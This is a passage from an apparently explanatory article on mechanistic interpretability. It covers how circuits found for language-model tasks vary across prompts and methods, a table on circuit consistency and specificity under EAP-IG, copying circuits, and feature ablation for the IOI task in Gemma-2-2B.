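Replacement values can supply a wrong answer. In seven of the ten worst docstring cases that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found, the replacement values came from one function, which had an argument called "file". The circuit tended to answer "file", although the function it was supposed to describe had no such argument.

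This complicates the repair experiment, because adding 63 nodes also gives the original heads more normal inputs. But the "snack" test suggests normal inputs aren't enough. "Snack" is as ordinary an object as "bone", yet information from it changed the answer on most of the 137 prompts, so the added heads must be passing on something specific about the object.

### One circuit for a whole task

A circuit for a task usually summarizes many prompts, but each error occurs on a single prompt. Li and Subramani measured how much this summary leaves out. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked a model's components by estimated importance and kept the top 10%. The task's circuit consisted of the components kept for at least half the prompts. They did this for six tasks and five models, once with attention heads and MLP blocks as the components and once with single neurons.

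A circuit is consistent if different prompts use mostly the same parts. It is specific if ablating it harms its own task more than ablating other tasks' circuits does. With importance scores from EAP-IG, neither kind of circuit had both properties:

| Circuit made of | Share of a prompt's components found in the task's circuit (median) | Extra fall in accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit |
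|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The larger components recur across prompts partly because they recur across tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP blocks. The circuits also depended on the method used to find them. Two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped less than EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks. These experiments measured only accuracy, so they don't show whether ablating different circuits leads to different wrong answers.

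However, different circuits can perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying text from five language models, using common words for some and rare words for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with one group of words generally worked on the others too. Two circuits that copy equally well could still fail on different inputs, and checking whether their errors agree would be a way to tell them apart.

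Li and Subramani found a clearer separation of roles for IOI when they ablated features in the language model Gemma-2-2B. Features are directions that a separate network has learned to pick out. Ablating the 256 features that most IOI prompts shared left accuracy at 100%. Ablating each prompt's own most important features instead lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. They concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. A circuit that keeps only what most prompts have in common could easily leave out the effect of a word like "bone".
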